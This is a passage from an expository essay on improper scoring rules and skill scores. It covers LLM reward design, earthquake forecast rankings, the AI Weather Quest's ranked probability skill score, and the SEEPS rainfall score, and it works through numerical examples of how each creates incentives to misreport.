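For a chapter of a thousand tokens, the baseline's exponent is about 0.001, so the pull toward the baseline is negligible. The same reward would noticeably distort one-word answers.

The way Gurung and Lapata turned the percentage into a reward matters more. Improvements below 0.05 percent earned 0, larger ones earned 0.5 or 0.9, and those of 2 percent or more earned the maximum of 1. They chose these steps because large improvements were rare early on. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans made perplexity 0.06 percent worse on average. But a plan that makes the real chapter much harder to predict earns 0, the same as a useless plan. Contests that reward gains and ignore losses have the same flaw. A model can then gain reward from a specific guess about the plot that is usually wrong but occasionally very helpful. Human judges preferred the trained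 model's chapters on almost all criteria, so the reward did improve the stories, but those judgments don't test whether the plans represented the uncertainty about the plot fairly.

A related method, RLPR, subtracts the baseline. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes RLPR as averaging the probabilities of the tokens in a reference answer, subtracting the same average computed without the model's reasoning, and clipping the difference. The subtraction doesn't change which report is optimal. But even without it, an average of raw probabilities is not a proper score, because its expected value is highest when the model puts all the probability on the most likely answer.

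### Dividing by everyone's total

Some contests need scores that add up to one, for instance when each score is used as a forecaster's chance of winning a prize. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores achieves this, but Witkowski and colleagues show that it gives forecasters a reason to misreport, even when the underlying score is strictly proper.

In their example, the score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The first forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.5, and the second will report 1. If the first forecaster honestly reports 0.5 and the event happens, the scores are 0.75 and 1, and the first forecaster's chance of the prize is 0.75/1.75 = 3/7. If the event does not happen, the second forecaster scores 0 and the first wins for sure. The first forecaster's overall chance is therefore 5/7, or about 71 percent. Reporting 0.8 instead raises the chance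 to 24/49 if the event happens and still guarantees the prize if it does not, so the overall chance rises to 73/98, or about 74 percent.

The tilting formula does not apply exactly here, because the divisor includes the forecaster's own score, but the same reasoning holds. If s is the forecaster's score and u is the rival's, the chance of winning is s/(s + u), and a small rise in s increases it at the rate u/(s + u)². This rate acts as the weight on each outcome. In the example, it is zero when the event does not happen, because the forecaster is already certain to win, so only the other outcome matters.

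When the rivals have similar forecasts, the rate is close to 1/(4u), which is larger for outcomes that surprise both of them. This biases reports toward the less likely outcome. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3 and the rival reports 0.3, the honest report wins half the time. The best report is about 0.375, though it raises the chance of winning by only a third of a percentage point.

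### The parimutuel gambling score

Earthquake researchers have used a score that divides by the average forecast of the competing models. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that tests forecasts against later earthquakes, divides a region into cells and asks each model for the probability of an earthquake in each one. Under the parimutuel gambling score, every model bets one unit per cell. It stakes its probability p on an earthquake and 1 − p on none, and the models share the pot in proportion to what they staked on the actual outcome. If the average forecast of the k models is m, model i receives

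pᵢ/m − 1 if there is an earthquake, and (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) − 1 if there is none.

The payoffs in each cell sum to zero. This method appealed to the researchers because they did not have to choose a reference model, and a model could be left out of the cells it did not cover.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, prove that the score is improper with three or more models. If the true probability is r, the expected payoff of model i works out to

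(pᵢ − m)(r − m) / (m(1 − m)).

Suppose there are three models and the second is perfect, so p₂ = r. Subtracting its expected payoff from the first model's gives (p₁ − r)(r − m) divided by the same positive quantity. Since m is the average of p₁, r and p₃, the sign of this difference is the sign of

(p₁ − r)(2r − p₁ − p₃).

The perfect model should never lose, but it does when this product is positive, which happens whenever p₁ lies strictly between r and 2r − p₃. If the third model's forecast is too high, the first can beat the perfect model by forecasting too low, and vice versa.

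Serafini and colleagues use a true probability of 0.001. If the third model forecasts 0.002, every forecast between 0 and 0.001 has a higher expected payoff than the perfect one. A forecast of 0.0005 has four times the perfect forecast's expected payoff. The range of wrong forecasts that beat the perfect one widens as the number of models grows. If the other models' forecasts average half the true probability, a forecast of up to twice the true probability can beat the perfect one with three models, and up to 10.5 times with twenty.

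In a large field, one model hardly affects the average forecast m, so the payoff formula makes its expected payoff nearly linear in its own forecast. The model then does best by reporting 0 if its belief is below the average and 1 if its belief is above it. Absolute error creates the same incentive, except that the switch from 0 to 1 happens at one half instead of at the average forecast.

With two models, the expected payoffs rank the models correctly. The first model's expected payoff is positive exactly when its forecast is closer to the truth than the second's, and Serafini and colleagues call the score proper in this case. But the honest report still does not give the highest expected payoff. If the reference model forecasts 0.004 and the true probability is 0.001, a forecast of 0 has a higher expected payoff than an honest forecast of 0.001. This matters in practice when researchers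 pair each model with the same reference and rank the models by their payoffs, as one study of Italian forecasts did.

To see how often this would mislead, Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 cells, each with a true probability of 0.001. They compared the true model with one that assigned a third of the true probability. They counted one model as preferred only when a confidence interval for the difference in expected scores excluded zero. The reference model for the gambling score assigned five times the true probability.

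| Score | Favors the true model | Favors the wrong model | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 20.8% | 0.05% | 79.1% |
| Log score | 30.3% | 0.05% | 69.6% |
| Gambling score against the reference | 0.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The proper scores usually could not tell the two models apart, which is unsurprising when only about ten earthquakes are expected. The gambling score distinguished them more often than the Brier score did, but it almost always favored the wrong one. In a more realistic test, Serafini and colleagues treated a real five-year forecast for Italy, with differing probabilities across 8,993 cells, as the truth. They added a competitor that gave five times the true values. With that competitor included, the gambling score had a higher expected value for any scaled-down copy of the truth than for the truth itself.

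They advise against using the score to compare several models and ask researchers to reconsider rankings based on it. They recommend the Brier or log score instead. They point out that the Brier score can also be used for models that skip cells, since it needs only a forecast and an outcome. Comparing such models still requires adjusting for difficulty, because a model that covers only quiet areas has easier cells.

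## Skill scores computed over a whole test set

Weather services usually divide only once. They add up the forecaster's errors over a season or a test set, add up the baseline's errors on the same questions, and publish

skill = 1 − Σ L(pᵢ, xᵢ) / Σ B(xᵢ).

When the errors are Brier scores, meteorologists call the result the Brier skill score. It is a ratio of sums, whereas dividing on each question and then averaging gives a mean of ratios. In the running example, if it rains on three days out of ten, the honest forecaster's skill is 16 percent as a ratio of sums but −548 percent as a mean of ratios.

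In 1973, Murphy compared the individual and collective skill scores and found that both are improper. The individual skill score, which divides separately for each forecast, may encourage considerable hedging. The collective skill score, which divides once for a whole collection, generally encourages only modest hedging, and less as the collection grows. Murphy judged it approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 forecasts or more.

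### The optimal report on a finite test set

Let D be the baseline's total error. A forecaster's report p on one question affects the expected skill only through the average of L(p, x)/D. The forecaster doesn't know D in advance, because it depends on how this question and all the others turn out. For each possible outcome x of the question, let

w(x) = E[1/D | x]

be the expected value of 1/D if that outcome occurs. The part of the expected skill that depends on p is then −Σ q(x) w(x) L(p, x), so the optimal report is again a tilted belief, now with w(x) as the weight:

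t(x) = q(x) w(x) / Σ q(y) w(y),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. With a single question, D is just B(x), and the distortion is as large as before. With many questions, one outcome barely changes the total, so the weights are nearly equal and t is close to q.

In the running example, the baseline's total grows by 0.81 for each wet day and by 0.01 for each dry one. Suppose there are ten independent days and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3 on each. Averaged over what might happen on the other nine, 1/D is 0.385 if the day in question is wet and 0.915 if it is dry. The optimal report is therefore

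(0.3 × 0.385) / (0.3 × 0.385 + 0.7 × 0.915) = 0.15.

| Independent questions | Optimal report | Expected skill of the honest report | Expected skill of the optimal report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | −548% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.15 | −14% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.293 | 15% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.299 | 16% | 16% |

With ten questions, the honest forecaster expects a negative skill score, worse than the baseline's constant zero, even though its belief about the weather is correct. About one ten-day sample in 35 has no rain. The baseline is then almost perfect, and the honest forecaster's skill is −800 percent. With a hundred questions, hedging raises the expected skill by only about 0.02 percentage points. For larger test sets, the optimal report in this example is below the forecaster's belief by roughly 0.67 divided by the number of questions.

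Murphy's figure of 100 is therefore reasonable for ordinary rain forecasts, but it isn't safe for rare events. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.003 on each of a hundred independent questions, and the baseline is 0.001. The event has a 74 percent chance of never happening, in which case D is only 0.0001. Samples with no events therefore dominate the expected value of 1/D, and the optimal report is less than one in a million. Whether a test set is large enough depends on how much D is likely to vary relative to its own size, and for rare events this depends mostly on how many events are expected.

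Correlated questions also weaken the protection. If a hundred weather stations always had the same weather, D would be a hundred times B(x), and the optimal report would be 0.005 again.

A forecaster who reports day by day can also adjust reports to the part of D that is already known. Suppose the forecaster believes that the last day of a ten-day test has a 0.3 chance of being wet. The optimal report for that day is 0.045 if the first nine days were all dry, and 0.245 if three of them were wet.

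Dividing by D doesn't change the ranking on a test set that has already been scored, because every forecaster's total error is divided by the same D. But it gives more weight in the expected skill to possible test sets on which the baseline does well. Hedging therefore helps a forecaster whose bonus grows with the skill score, or a model whose training reward is a skill score computed on each small batch. Contests that use only the final ranking create different incentives, which don't come from dividing by D.

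### Fixing the divisor in advance

The distortion disappears exactly when D is a constant fixed in advance, because dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal report. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain how this works with climatology, the long-run frequency π of an event. If verifiers estimate π from data outside the test set, they can divide the average Brier score by π(1 − π), the score a constant forecast of π would get in the long run. This number depends on neither the forecasts nor the outcomes in the test, so the skill score stays proper.

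Jolliffe and Stephenson note that verifiers usually estimate π by the sample climatology, the share of test days on which the event happened. The divisor then depends on the outcomes, so the score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. They point out that Mason, in a 2004 paper on climatology as a reference, wrongly claimed that this version is proper. The score is also undefined if the event never happens during the test, because the divisor is then zero.

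Fixing the baseline's forecast in advance isn't enough if the score is divided by the baseline's actual error. In the running example, the baseline forecast is always 0.1, but its average error is 0.01 in a test with no rain and 0.25 in a test where it rains on 30% of days. Over a hundred days, the optimal report for a belief of 0.3 is exactly 0.3 if the divisor is the constant 0.09, but 0.293 if the divisor is the baseline's actual error. If the baseline is sample climatology, the optimal report is about 0.296, excluding the extremely unlikely case of a test with no rain.

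With a constant divisor, the baseline no longer scores zero, which may explain why many verifiers prefer to divide by the actual error. If it rains on three days out of ten, dividing by 0.09 gives the baseline a skill of −178 percent and the honest forecaster one of −133 percent. The honest forecaster correctly ranks higher, but readers can't tell from the sign of a score whether a forecaster beat the baseline. Murphy also identified standardized versions of the Brier score that are strictly proper, and Winkler's later rule is strictly proper too.

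### Bias, interpretation and uncertainty

Skill scores have also drawn criticism unrelated to hedging. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a score of 100 percent usually can't be achieved. Forecasters can't observe the present state of the atmosphere exactly, so even a perfect weather model would produce a range of possible outcomes. In the running example, a forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is exactly 0.3 every day has a long-run skill of 16 percent, and no forecast based on the same information could do better. A reader might easily mistake the remaining 84 percent for room for improvement. The score of the best possible probability forecast would be a better benchmark, but nobody knows that score in practice.

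Wheatcroft also shows that skill scores are biased in small samples. Suppose two systems predict a quantity such as temperature, and their errors are independent draws from the same bell curve. Neither is better, so the skill of one relative to the other should be zero on average. But when skill is computed from squared errors on N forecasts, its expected value is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −25 percent for ten forecasts and about −2 percent for a hundred. In simulations with equally good probability forecasts, Wheatcroft also found bias in the skill-score forms of the Brier and log scores, but none in the plain difference between two scores. A significance test based on the skill score would therefore lead people to conclude too often that the reference forecast is better. Both the bias and the incentive to hedge arise because the expected value of a ratio with an uncertain divisor differs from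 the ratio of the expected values.

Wheatcroft's last objection is that the division discards useful information. A difference between two base-2 log scores is the average number of bits gained, which can be converted into the factor by which one forecaster put more probability on what happened. The skill score alone isn't enough to recover that factor. Wheatcroft therefore prefers raw scores and differences. Differences also leave the optimal report unchanged, an advantage Wheatcroft doesn't discuss.

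Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that a difference in expected scores means little by itself, whereas a skill of 10 percent may justify adopting a new method and a skill of 1 percent may not. This seems right for the Brier score, since few people have a feel for a difference of 0.04, but not for the log score, where a difference in bits has a clear meaning. They exclude the log score from their treatment of skill scores because its expected value need not be positive.

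They also write that skill scores "incentivize the forecaster correctly". This is true of the skill score they define, which divides one expected score by another, because the benchmark's expected score is a constant. Published skill scores are ratios of averages over a finite test set, and the claim is only approximately true of them.

The main contribution of Pohle and colleagues is a way to show the uncertainty in many skill scores at once. Researchers often compare methods over several forecast horizons and draw a separate confidence interval for each, which makes it likely that at least one interval misses the true value. Pohle and colleagues instead construct bands that have a chosen probability of containing all the true values. They used this method to compare an economic model whose parameters change over time with one whose parameters are fixed. The first had a skill of 15 percent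 relative to the second at the shortest horizon, and less at longer ones. Allowing for dependence between successive quarters roughly doubled the width of the intervals, and covering all horizons jointly widened them considerably more. With both adjustments, the first model's advantage was statistically significant only up to the third quarter.

### The AI Weather Quest

The AI Weather Quest, a current competition for machine-learning forecasts three and four weeks ahead, scores forecasts with a ratio of sums. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) opened it in August 2025. Every Thursday, teams submit forecasts of temperature, sea-level pressure and precipitation around the world. At each point on the map, they divide the range of past values for that time of year into fifths and give a probability for each fifth. The baseline gives each fifth a probability of 20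 percent.

The Quest measures errors with the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories. For each boundary between categories, it takes the forecast probability that the result falls below that boundary, subtracts 1 if the result did fall below it and 0 otherwise, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, so a near miss adds less to it than a distant one. If the lowest fifth occurs, the baseline's score is 0.8² + 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 1.2. If the middle fifth occurs, it is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.4.

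The baseline's error thus depends on the outcome, even though its forecast is uniform. Its ordinary Brier score, summed over the five categories, would be 0.8 whatever happened, so dividing each forecast's score by it would be harmless. Dividing by the ranked score would pull reports toward the middle. The table shows the optimal report for a forecaster who knows only the climatology and so believes that each fifth has a 20 percent probability.

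| | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's score if this fifth occurs | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Optimal report, dividing on each forecast | 11% | 22% | 33% | 22% | 11% |
| Optimal report, 13 independent forecasts pooled | 19.2% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Optimal report, 100 independent forecasts pooled | 19.9% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.0% | 19.9% |

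If the Quest divided separately for each forecast, the report in the second row would have an expected skill of 3.7 percent. Genuine skill at this range is also small. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ECMWF machine-learning model had an average skill of 3 percent for 2025. An entrant with no knowledge of the coming weather could have appeared to beat that model. Under the pooled score, the same report has a long-run skill of −3.1 percent.

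The Quest avoids this problem by adding up the errors before dividing. For a 13-week period, the formula in ECMWF's *Evaluation System* sums the forecast's and the baseline's scores separately over all weeks and map points, weighted by area, and then takes the ratio of the two sums. One passage on the same page describes period scores as means of weekly skill scores, but the formula given by Guan and colleagues and the example in ECMWF's *Forecast Evaluation*, the manual for the official scoring code, also use a ratio of sums.

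The map has 121 by 240 points, but neighboring points often have similar weather, so the number of independent forecasts is much smaller and hard to determine. A test on ECMWF's user forum gives a rough idea of how much the divisor varies. In *Question about RPSS Evaluation*, Peng_Lu scored two temperature forecasts for a week in March 2025, one with all the probability on the highest fifth everywhere and the other with all of it on the lowest. Both got the same score, which led ECMWF to find and fix a fault in the code. Another participant later got −1.184 and −1.623 for the two forecasts.

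The ranked probability scores of these two forecasts add up to 4 whatever the outcome. If the weekly score is also a ratio of sums, the baseline's average error that week was 4/(2.184 + 2.623) = 0.83. Its expected value under climatology is 0.8, so the global divisor was about 4 percent higher than expected. If an extreme result at one place always came with a divisor 4 percent larger, the weight on that result would fall by about 4 percent, and the optimal report would drop from 20 percent to about 19.4 percent. The effect over 13 weeks should be smaller, unless the divisor's departures from its expected value persist from week to week. One week is little evidence, but it suggests that pooling removes nearly all of the distortion.

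Dividing by a constant 0.8 would remove the remaining distortion. But the uniform forecast would then have scored about −4 percent that week instead of zero, which the Quest uses to mark the level of climatology. Keeping that mark seems worth the tiny distortion, especially because every team is compared on the same points and the divisor can't change the ranking for any one variable. Teams also have to submit every week with the same model to appear in the period rankings, so they can't skip weeks that look difficult.

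### What the contest found

Beating the baseline at this range is difficult. In *The AI Weather Quest*, Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2025) tested six operational weather models on a year of forecasts from before the competition and found that only two consistently beat climatology. Part of the problem was the number of runs. If a center makes m runs that behave like random draws from climatology and reports the share of runs in each fifth, its long-run skill is −1/m, or −2 percent with 50 runs. After Talib and colleagues adjusted for the number of runs, the Korean and Japanese systems also beat climatology for temperature and pressure. The competition makes no such adjustment, so teams can improve their scores by moving noisy shares toward 20 percent. The smoothed shares are better estimates of the probabilities, so reporting them isn't hedging.

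Guan and colleagues' entry, MicroDuet, finished first among 34 teams for all three variables at both lead times in the first competitive season, from September to November 2025. Its precipitation skill was only 6 to 7 percent, while all six operational models scored below zero even after correction for their known biases. MicroDuet also finished first at both lead times the following season.

The skill score had little opportunity to distort MicroDuet because Guan and colleagues used it only to choose among three ways of combining two corrected models. They corrected existing forecasts using past average errors and regressions that minimized squared error, and they chose among settings using the ranked probability score itself. They also repaired forecasts in which the probability of falling below a higher boundary was smaller than that of falling below a lower one. This repair never worsens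 the score, whatever the weather turns out to be, so it is safe under any weighting of the outcomes.

The differences among good entries are harder to establish. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) analyzed 29 weeks of the contest and found ECMWF's machine-learning entry narrowly ahead of its physics-based model on the average of the three variables. They describe the two as comparable and warn that the sample is short. They also mapped skill point by point and caution that very dry regions can inflate relative scores. Each point on the map has its own divisor with only 29 terms, so pooling protects its score much less than the global score.

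ECMWF reports that more than 45 teams had taken part by the end of the first year, and that the number of teams and models scoring above climatology had grown over successive periods.

### Two new variables

ECMWF added two variables for the Quest's second year, and both produce far fewer forecasts to pool. One is the number of tropical storm days in an ocean basin, sorted into three categories. The other is the state of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a disturbance of cloud, rain and wind that moves eastward through the tropics. This variable has nine categories, one for a weak oscillation and eight for the phases of an active one. The Quest scores it with a Brier skill score on one day per forecast week. ECMWF's *Whats Next presentation* (2026) scheduled a non-competitive trial of both variables from August 13, 2026, and the start of the next period for November 12.

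ECMWF describes the scoring in two conflicting ways. In its rules, it sums the oscillation's errors over a period before dividing. In the manual for the scoring code, it instead averages the skill scores of individual forecasts, for both the oscillation and tropical storms. If ECMWF follows the manual, the new variables have an incentive problem that the original three don't have.

Suppose climatology gives each of the three tropical storm categories a probability of one third. The baseline's ranked probability score is then 5/9 if the lowest or highest category occurs and 2/9 if the middle one does. A forecaster who agrees with climatology would maximize expected skill, at 6.7 percent, by reporting 22, 56 and 22 percent. Summing the forecast's and the baseline's scores over 13 independent weeks before dividing would bring the optimal report to about 33, 35 and 33 percent.

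The incentive to misreport is also strong for the oscillation. If climatology gives the weak state a 40 percent chance and each active phase 7.5 percent, the baseline's squared errors add up to 0.405 when the oscillation is weak and 1.055 when it is active. When separate skill scores are averaged, a forecaster who believes climatology maximizes the expected score by reporting a 63 percent chance of the weak state, which gives an expected skill of nearly 10 percent. Pooling 13 independent weeks would reduce that report to about 42 percent, but successive weeks of the real oscillation are related, so somewhat more of the distortion would probably remain.

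## Rainfall scores adjusted to local climate

A skill score against climatology gives zero to a constant forecast of the long-run frequency and, on average, a worse score to any other constant forecast. Some meteorologists thought this odd, because someone who always forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain and someone who always forecasts 50 percent know equally little about tomorrow, so perhaps they should get the same score. A score is called equitable if every constant forecast has the same expected score when outcomes follow the local climate. Random forecasts then have that expected score too, because theirs is an average over constant ones.

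Gandin and Murphy introduced the term in 1992 for forecasts that name a category, such as "rain" or "no rain", without a probability. Simple scores for such forecasts are easy to exploit. A forecaster who predicts rain every day gets a perfect hit rate, which is the share of rainy days that were predicted. The Peirce skill score, which dates from 1884, subtracts the share of dry days on which the forecaster predicted rain from the hit rate, so constant forecasts get zero. Gandin and Murphy also worried about scores that penalize a forecast by how many categories it misses by. A forecast of the middle category never misses by much, so these scores encourage forecasters to predict near-normal weather too often.

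Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) discussed another problem in *Equitability revisited*. If two useless systems get different scores, developers could add some real skill to the lower-scoring one and it could still rank below the other.

### How SEEPS works

*A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction* (Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2010) introduced an equitable rainfall score called SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space). SEEPS classifies each day's forecast and observed rainfall as dry, light or heavy. A day with at most 0.2 mm is dry. It uses local records to set the boundary between light and heavy rain so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. In Europe, this boundary is usually between 3 and 10 mm. The table shows the penalties for a place where half of all days are dry.

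| Forecast | Dry day (50%) | Light rain (33%) | Heavy rain (17%) | Expected penalty if always forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

These penalties come from applying the same rule at both boundaries, dry/light and light/heavy. Let c be the local frequency of days with rain above the boundary. Forecasting below the boundary when the rain exceeds it has a penalty of 1/(2c), and the opposite mistake has a penalty of 1/(2(1 − c)). Always forecasting "below" is wrong with probability c, and always forecasting "above" is wrong with probability 1 − c, so either strategy has an expected penalty of one half at each boundary, or 1 in total.

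Missing a rare event brings a much larger penalty than falsely forecasting one. Where 85 percent of days are dry, a forecast of "dry" receives a penalty of 13.33 if heavy rain falls, while a forecast of "heavy" receives only 1.11 if the day stays dry. Rodwell and colleagues wanted this imbalance because it encourages developers to build models that can produce every kind of weather. They excluded places where fewer than 10 percent or more than 85 percent of days are dry, because the penalties there become extreme.

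### Why equitability conflicts with propriety

Researchers later tried to make scores for probability forecasts equitable as well. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a smooth score for a yes-or-no event can't be both proper and equitable. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for reporting p if the event happens, and S₀(p) the penalty if it does not. A forecaster with belief q expects a penalty of

(1 − q)S₀(p) + qS₁(p).

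If the score is proper, this expression is lowest at p = q, so its slope there is zero. Since that has to hold for every belief,

(1 − p)S₀′(p) + pS₁′(p) = 0 for every p between 0 and 1.

Now let π be the local frequency of the event. If the score is equitable, the expected penalty of always reporting p is the same for every p, so

(1 − π)S₀′(p) + πS₁′(p) = 0 for every p between 0 and 1.

Propriety makes the ratio S₀′/S₁′ equal to −p/(1 − p), which varies with the report p, while equitability fixes it at −π/(1 − π). When p differs from π, both equations can hold only if both slopes are zero, so a smooth score that satisfied both conditions would be the same for every report.

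The proof covers scores that are averages over separate forecasts, but not skill scores whose divisor depends on the whole test set. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspected that propriety and equitability conflict there too. They considered propriety more fundamental, and thought equitability was largely irrelevant for probability forecasts but important for forecasts without probabilities.

In August 2026, Taggart and Loveday showed that a score can have both properties if the penalty can jump as the report changes. Their simplest rule gives a penalty of π if the report is above π and the event does not happen, 1 − π if the report is at or below π and the event happens, and zero otherwise. In the running example, π is 0.1 and the forecaster's belief is 0.3. Any report above 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and any other report has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. No report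 has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, so the rule is proper. But reports of 0.11 and 1 have the same expected penalty as the honest one, so the rule is not strictly proper.

No equitable score for probabilities can be strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the climatology, every report has the same expected result under an equitable score, whereas a strictly proper score must give reporting the climatology a better expected result than any other report.

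Taggart and Loveday found the same weakness in the diagonal score, which other researchers had proposed in 2018 for forecasts of a full probability distribution. The diagonal score compares each percentile of the forecast with the same percentile of the climate, but it only uses whether the forecast's is higher or lower, not by how much. Suppose daily maximum temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 10, and the forecaster believes that tomorrow's maximum has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 4. A forecast with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 1 has the same expected score as the honest one. A forecast with a mean of 21.3 and a standard deviation of 9 does too, although it is hardly different from the climate.

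An equitable score for probabilities can also be improper. Researchers used one to verify the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's seasonal forecasts for 1998 to 2003, which gave probabilities for the lowest, middle and highest third of past values. They averaged an equitable score for single categories, weighting it by the forecast probabilities. If a forecaster believes the three probabilities are 5, 65 and 30 percent, the honest report has an expected score of 0.10 (higher is better). Claiming certainty in the highest third has an expected score of 0.16, even though the forecaster believes the middle third is more than twice as likely.

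### Crossing points

SEEPS scores forecasts of a single amount or category, so an unsure forecaster has to choose one of many possibilities. Suppose rainfall exceeds some boundary with local frequency c, and the forecaster believes it will do so this time with probability r. Forecasting "above" has an expected penalty of (1 − r)/(2(1 − c)), and forecasting "below" has one of r/(2c). The expected penalty for "above" is smaller exactly when r is greater than c. The forecaster should therefore say "above" whenever rainfall above the boundary is more likely than usual, even if it is still very unlikely.

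The same reasoning works for a forecast in millimeters. A forecast of x mm is above every boundary lower than x and below every boundary higher than x. Suppose the forecaster thinks rain is more likely than usual to exceed every amount up to some value, and less likely than usual to exceed any amount beyond it. Forecasting that value is then the best choice at every boundary. This value is called a crossing point because the forecaster's cumulative distribution (the probability of getting at most a given amount) crosses the climate's there, from below to above.

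Curves can cross this way more than once. Each crossing point is then better than the amounts around it, and the weights on the boundaries determine which crossing point is best overall. For SEEPS, if the curves cross only once, any amount in the same category as the crossing point is optimal.

In an example from Taggart and Loveday, a forecaster believes the chances of a dry day, light rain and heavy rain are 40, 50 and 10 percent. The optimal forecast under SEEPS is "dry" where 30 percent of days are dry, "light" where 50 percent are, and "heavy" where 80 percent are. In the driest of these places, heavy rain falls on only 6.7 percent of days, so a 10 percent chance is unusually high. The expected penalties there are 2.25 for "dry", 1.00 for "light" and 0.73 for "heavy".

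### One weather system in nine climates

To see how large this effect can be, Taggart and Loveday imagined a weather system that brings showers to nine places. The forecaster believes that each place has a 65 percent chance of some rain, a 23 percent chance of more than 5 mm and a 2.5 percent chance of more than 10 mm. The median of the forecast is 2.5 mm and the mean is 2.9 mm. The places differ only in climate, with the usual chance of rain ranging from 10 percent in the driest to 90 percent in the wettest.

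The forecaster believes there is a 65 percent chance of rain, but only about a 1 percent chance of more than 11.6 mm. Under an equitable score that takes every possible boundary into account, the optimal forecast was still 11.6 mm in the driest climate and 0 mm in the wettest. Under SEEPS, the forecaster should predict heavy rain (more than about 6 mm) in the four driest climates, a dry day in the three wettest, and light rain only in the two in between.

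For comparison, they used a version of FIRM, a family of scores for forecasts in categories. This version has the same three categories as SEEPS, but the penalty is one half for each category the forecast is off by, whatever the climate. The best forecast is always the category that contains the median, which is light rain in all nine places. Gandin and Murphy had used an equivalent score as their example of what equitable scores should replace. It has the drawback they described, since a forecaster should not predict heavy rain until its probability reaches one half.

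The experiment shows what SEEPS rewards but doesn't show how any real model behaves. Taggart and Loveday conclude that SEEPS favors a model that predicts rain too readily in dry climates and not readily enough in wet ones. People using forecasts tuned to SEEPS would need to know the local climate to interpret them.

This can be useful if the aim is to flag unusual weather. *Forecasting extreme events with the crossing-point forecast* (Ben Bouallegue, 2024) describes an ECMWF product that expresses the crossing point as an index from 0 to 1 for high-impact weather. Ben Bouallègue and Taillardat (2025) proved that the matching quantile of a well-calibrated forecast gives the best expected Peirce skill score for any event, and applied it to daily rain in France. Users can interpret such an index correctly if they know what it is, but a map that shows the same forecast as millimeters of rain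 would be misleading.

### Are the forecasts as varied as the weather?

Rodwell and colleagues also argued that equitable scores encourage "refinement", meaning that a system forecasts each category as often as it occurs. They chose the SEEPS weights partly to encourage this. A system that never forecasts dry days, or never forecasts heavy rain, has an expected penalty of at least one half, however good it is otherwise.

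Taggart and Loveday tested the broader claim with a simple model in which each day's value is a predictable part plus random noise. The forecaster knows the correct distribution every day and issues either its mean or its crossing point. The table shows what their formulas give when observations have a standard deviation of 3.

| | Noise twice as large as the predictable part | Predictable part twice as large as the noise |
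|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of mean forecasts | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation of crossing-point forecasts | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| Mean forecasts in the middle third of the climate | 66% | 37% |
| Crossing-point forecasts in the middle third | 8% | 21% |

Mean forecasts vary too little, so they fall in the middle third too often, as Gandin and Murphy feared. Crossing-point forecasts vary too much and fall there too rarely. An equitable score therefore replaces a bias toward normal weather with a bias toward extremes. Both biases shrink as forecasts improve, and when the weather is fairly predictable, the means are much closer to the observed distribution.

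### Hedging before and after the fact

Rodwell and colleagues defended SEEPS as resistant to hedging. They considered a developer who relabels some of a system's forecasts without any new information about the weather. Suppose the developer changes a share d of all forecasts from "dry" to "light". If p₁ is the local frequency of dry days and h is the share of "dry" forecasts that turn out to be right, the average penalty changes by

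d(h − p₁) / (2p₁(1 − p₁)).

Relabeling therefore helps only if days forecast as "dry" turn out dry less often than days overall. If half of all days are dry and 70 percent of "dry" forecasts are right, relabeling enough "dry" forecasts to make up a tenth of all forecasts raises the average penalty by 0.04. Similar conditions hold for other changes between neighboring categories. Rodwell and colleagues concluded that hedging can improve a SEEPS score only if the system was already very poor.

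Taggart and Loveday reply that this is hedging after the fact. The developer looks at past forecasts and outcomes and changes forecasts without distinguishing one day from another. Murphy and other earlier authors meant hedging before the fact, when a forecaster is deciding what to report about tomorrow, and this is the kind that proper scores discourage. SEEPS can't reward honest probabilities because it scores only a single amount or category. It rewards a particular way of converting probabilities into that amount or category, and the nine-climate experiment shows how strongly the rewarded conversion depends on the local climate.

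Another problem with the defense is that the relabeling test can rate a forecaster as very poor even when the probabilities are correct and the forecast names the most likely category. Consider again the place where 80 percent of days are dry, and a forecaster who says "light" whenever the chances are 40 percent dry, 50 percent light and 10 percent heavy. Heavy rain follows 10 percent of these forecasts, compared with 6.7 percent of all days. Relabeling them all as "heavy" would cut their average penalty from 1.00 to 0.73, so the test rates this forecaster as very poor.

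Rodwell and colleagues limited their argument to changes in physics-based models and said it did not rule out hedging through statistical post-processing of a model's output. That exception matters more now because the physical constraints they relied on do not apply to a neural network that learns to predict rainfall from past data.

### AI models judged by SEEPS

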